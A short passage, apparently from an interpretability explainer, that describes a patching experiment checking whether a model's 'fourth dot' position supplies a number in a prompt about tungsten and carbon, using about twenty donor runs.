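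All of this would describe the fourth dot only in general. To test the run about tungsten and carbon, the experimenter can keep it fixed as the target and insert the fourth dot's state from about twenty donors with different first numbers. If the number that rises most is nearly always the donor's first number plus 6, and inserting states from the same donors at the other dots and the label has little effect, then the fourth dot supplied the first number in that run. It would be wise to repeat the test on the 8-bit version of the model, in case the effect appears at the eighth dot instead.
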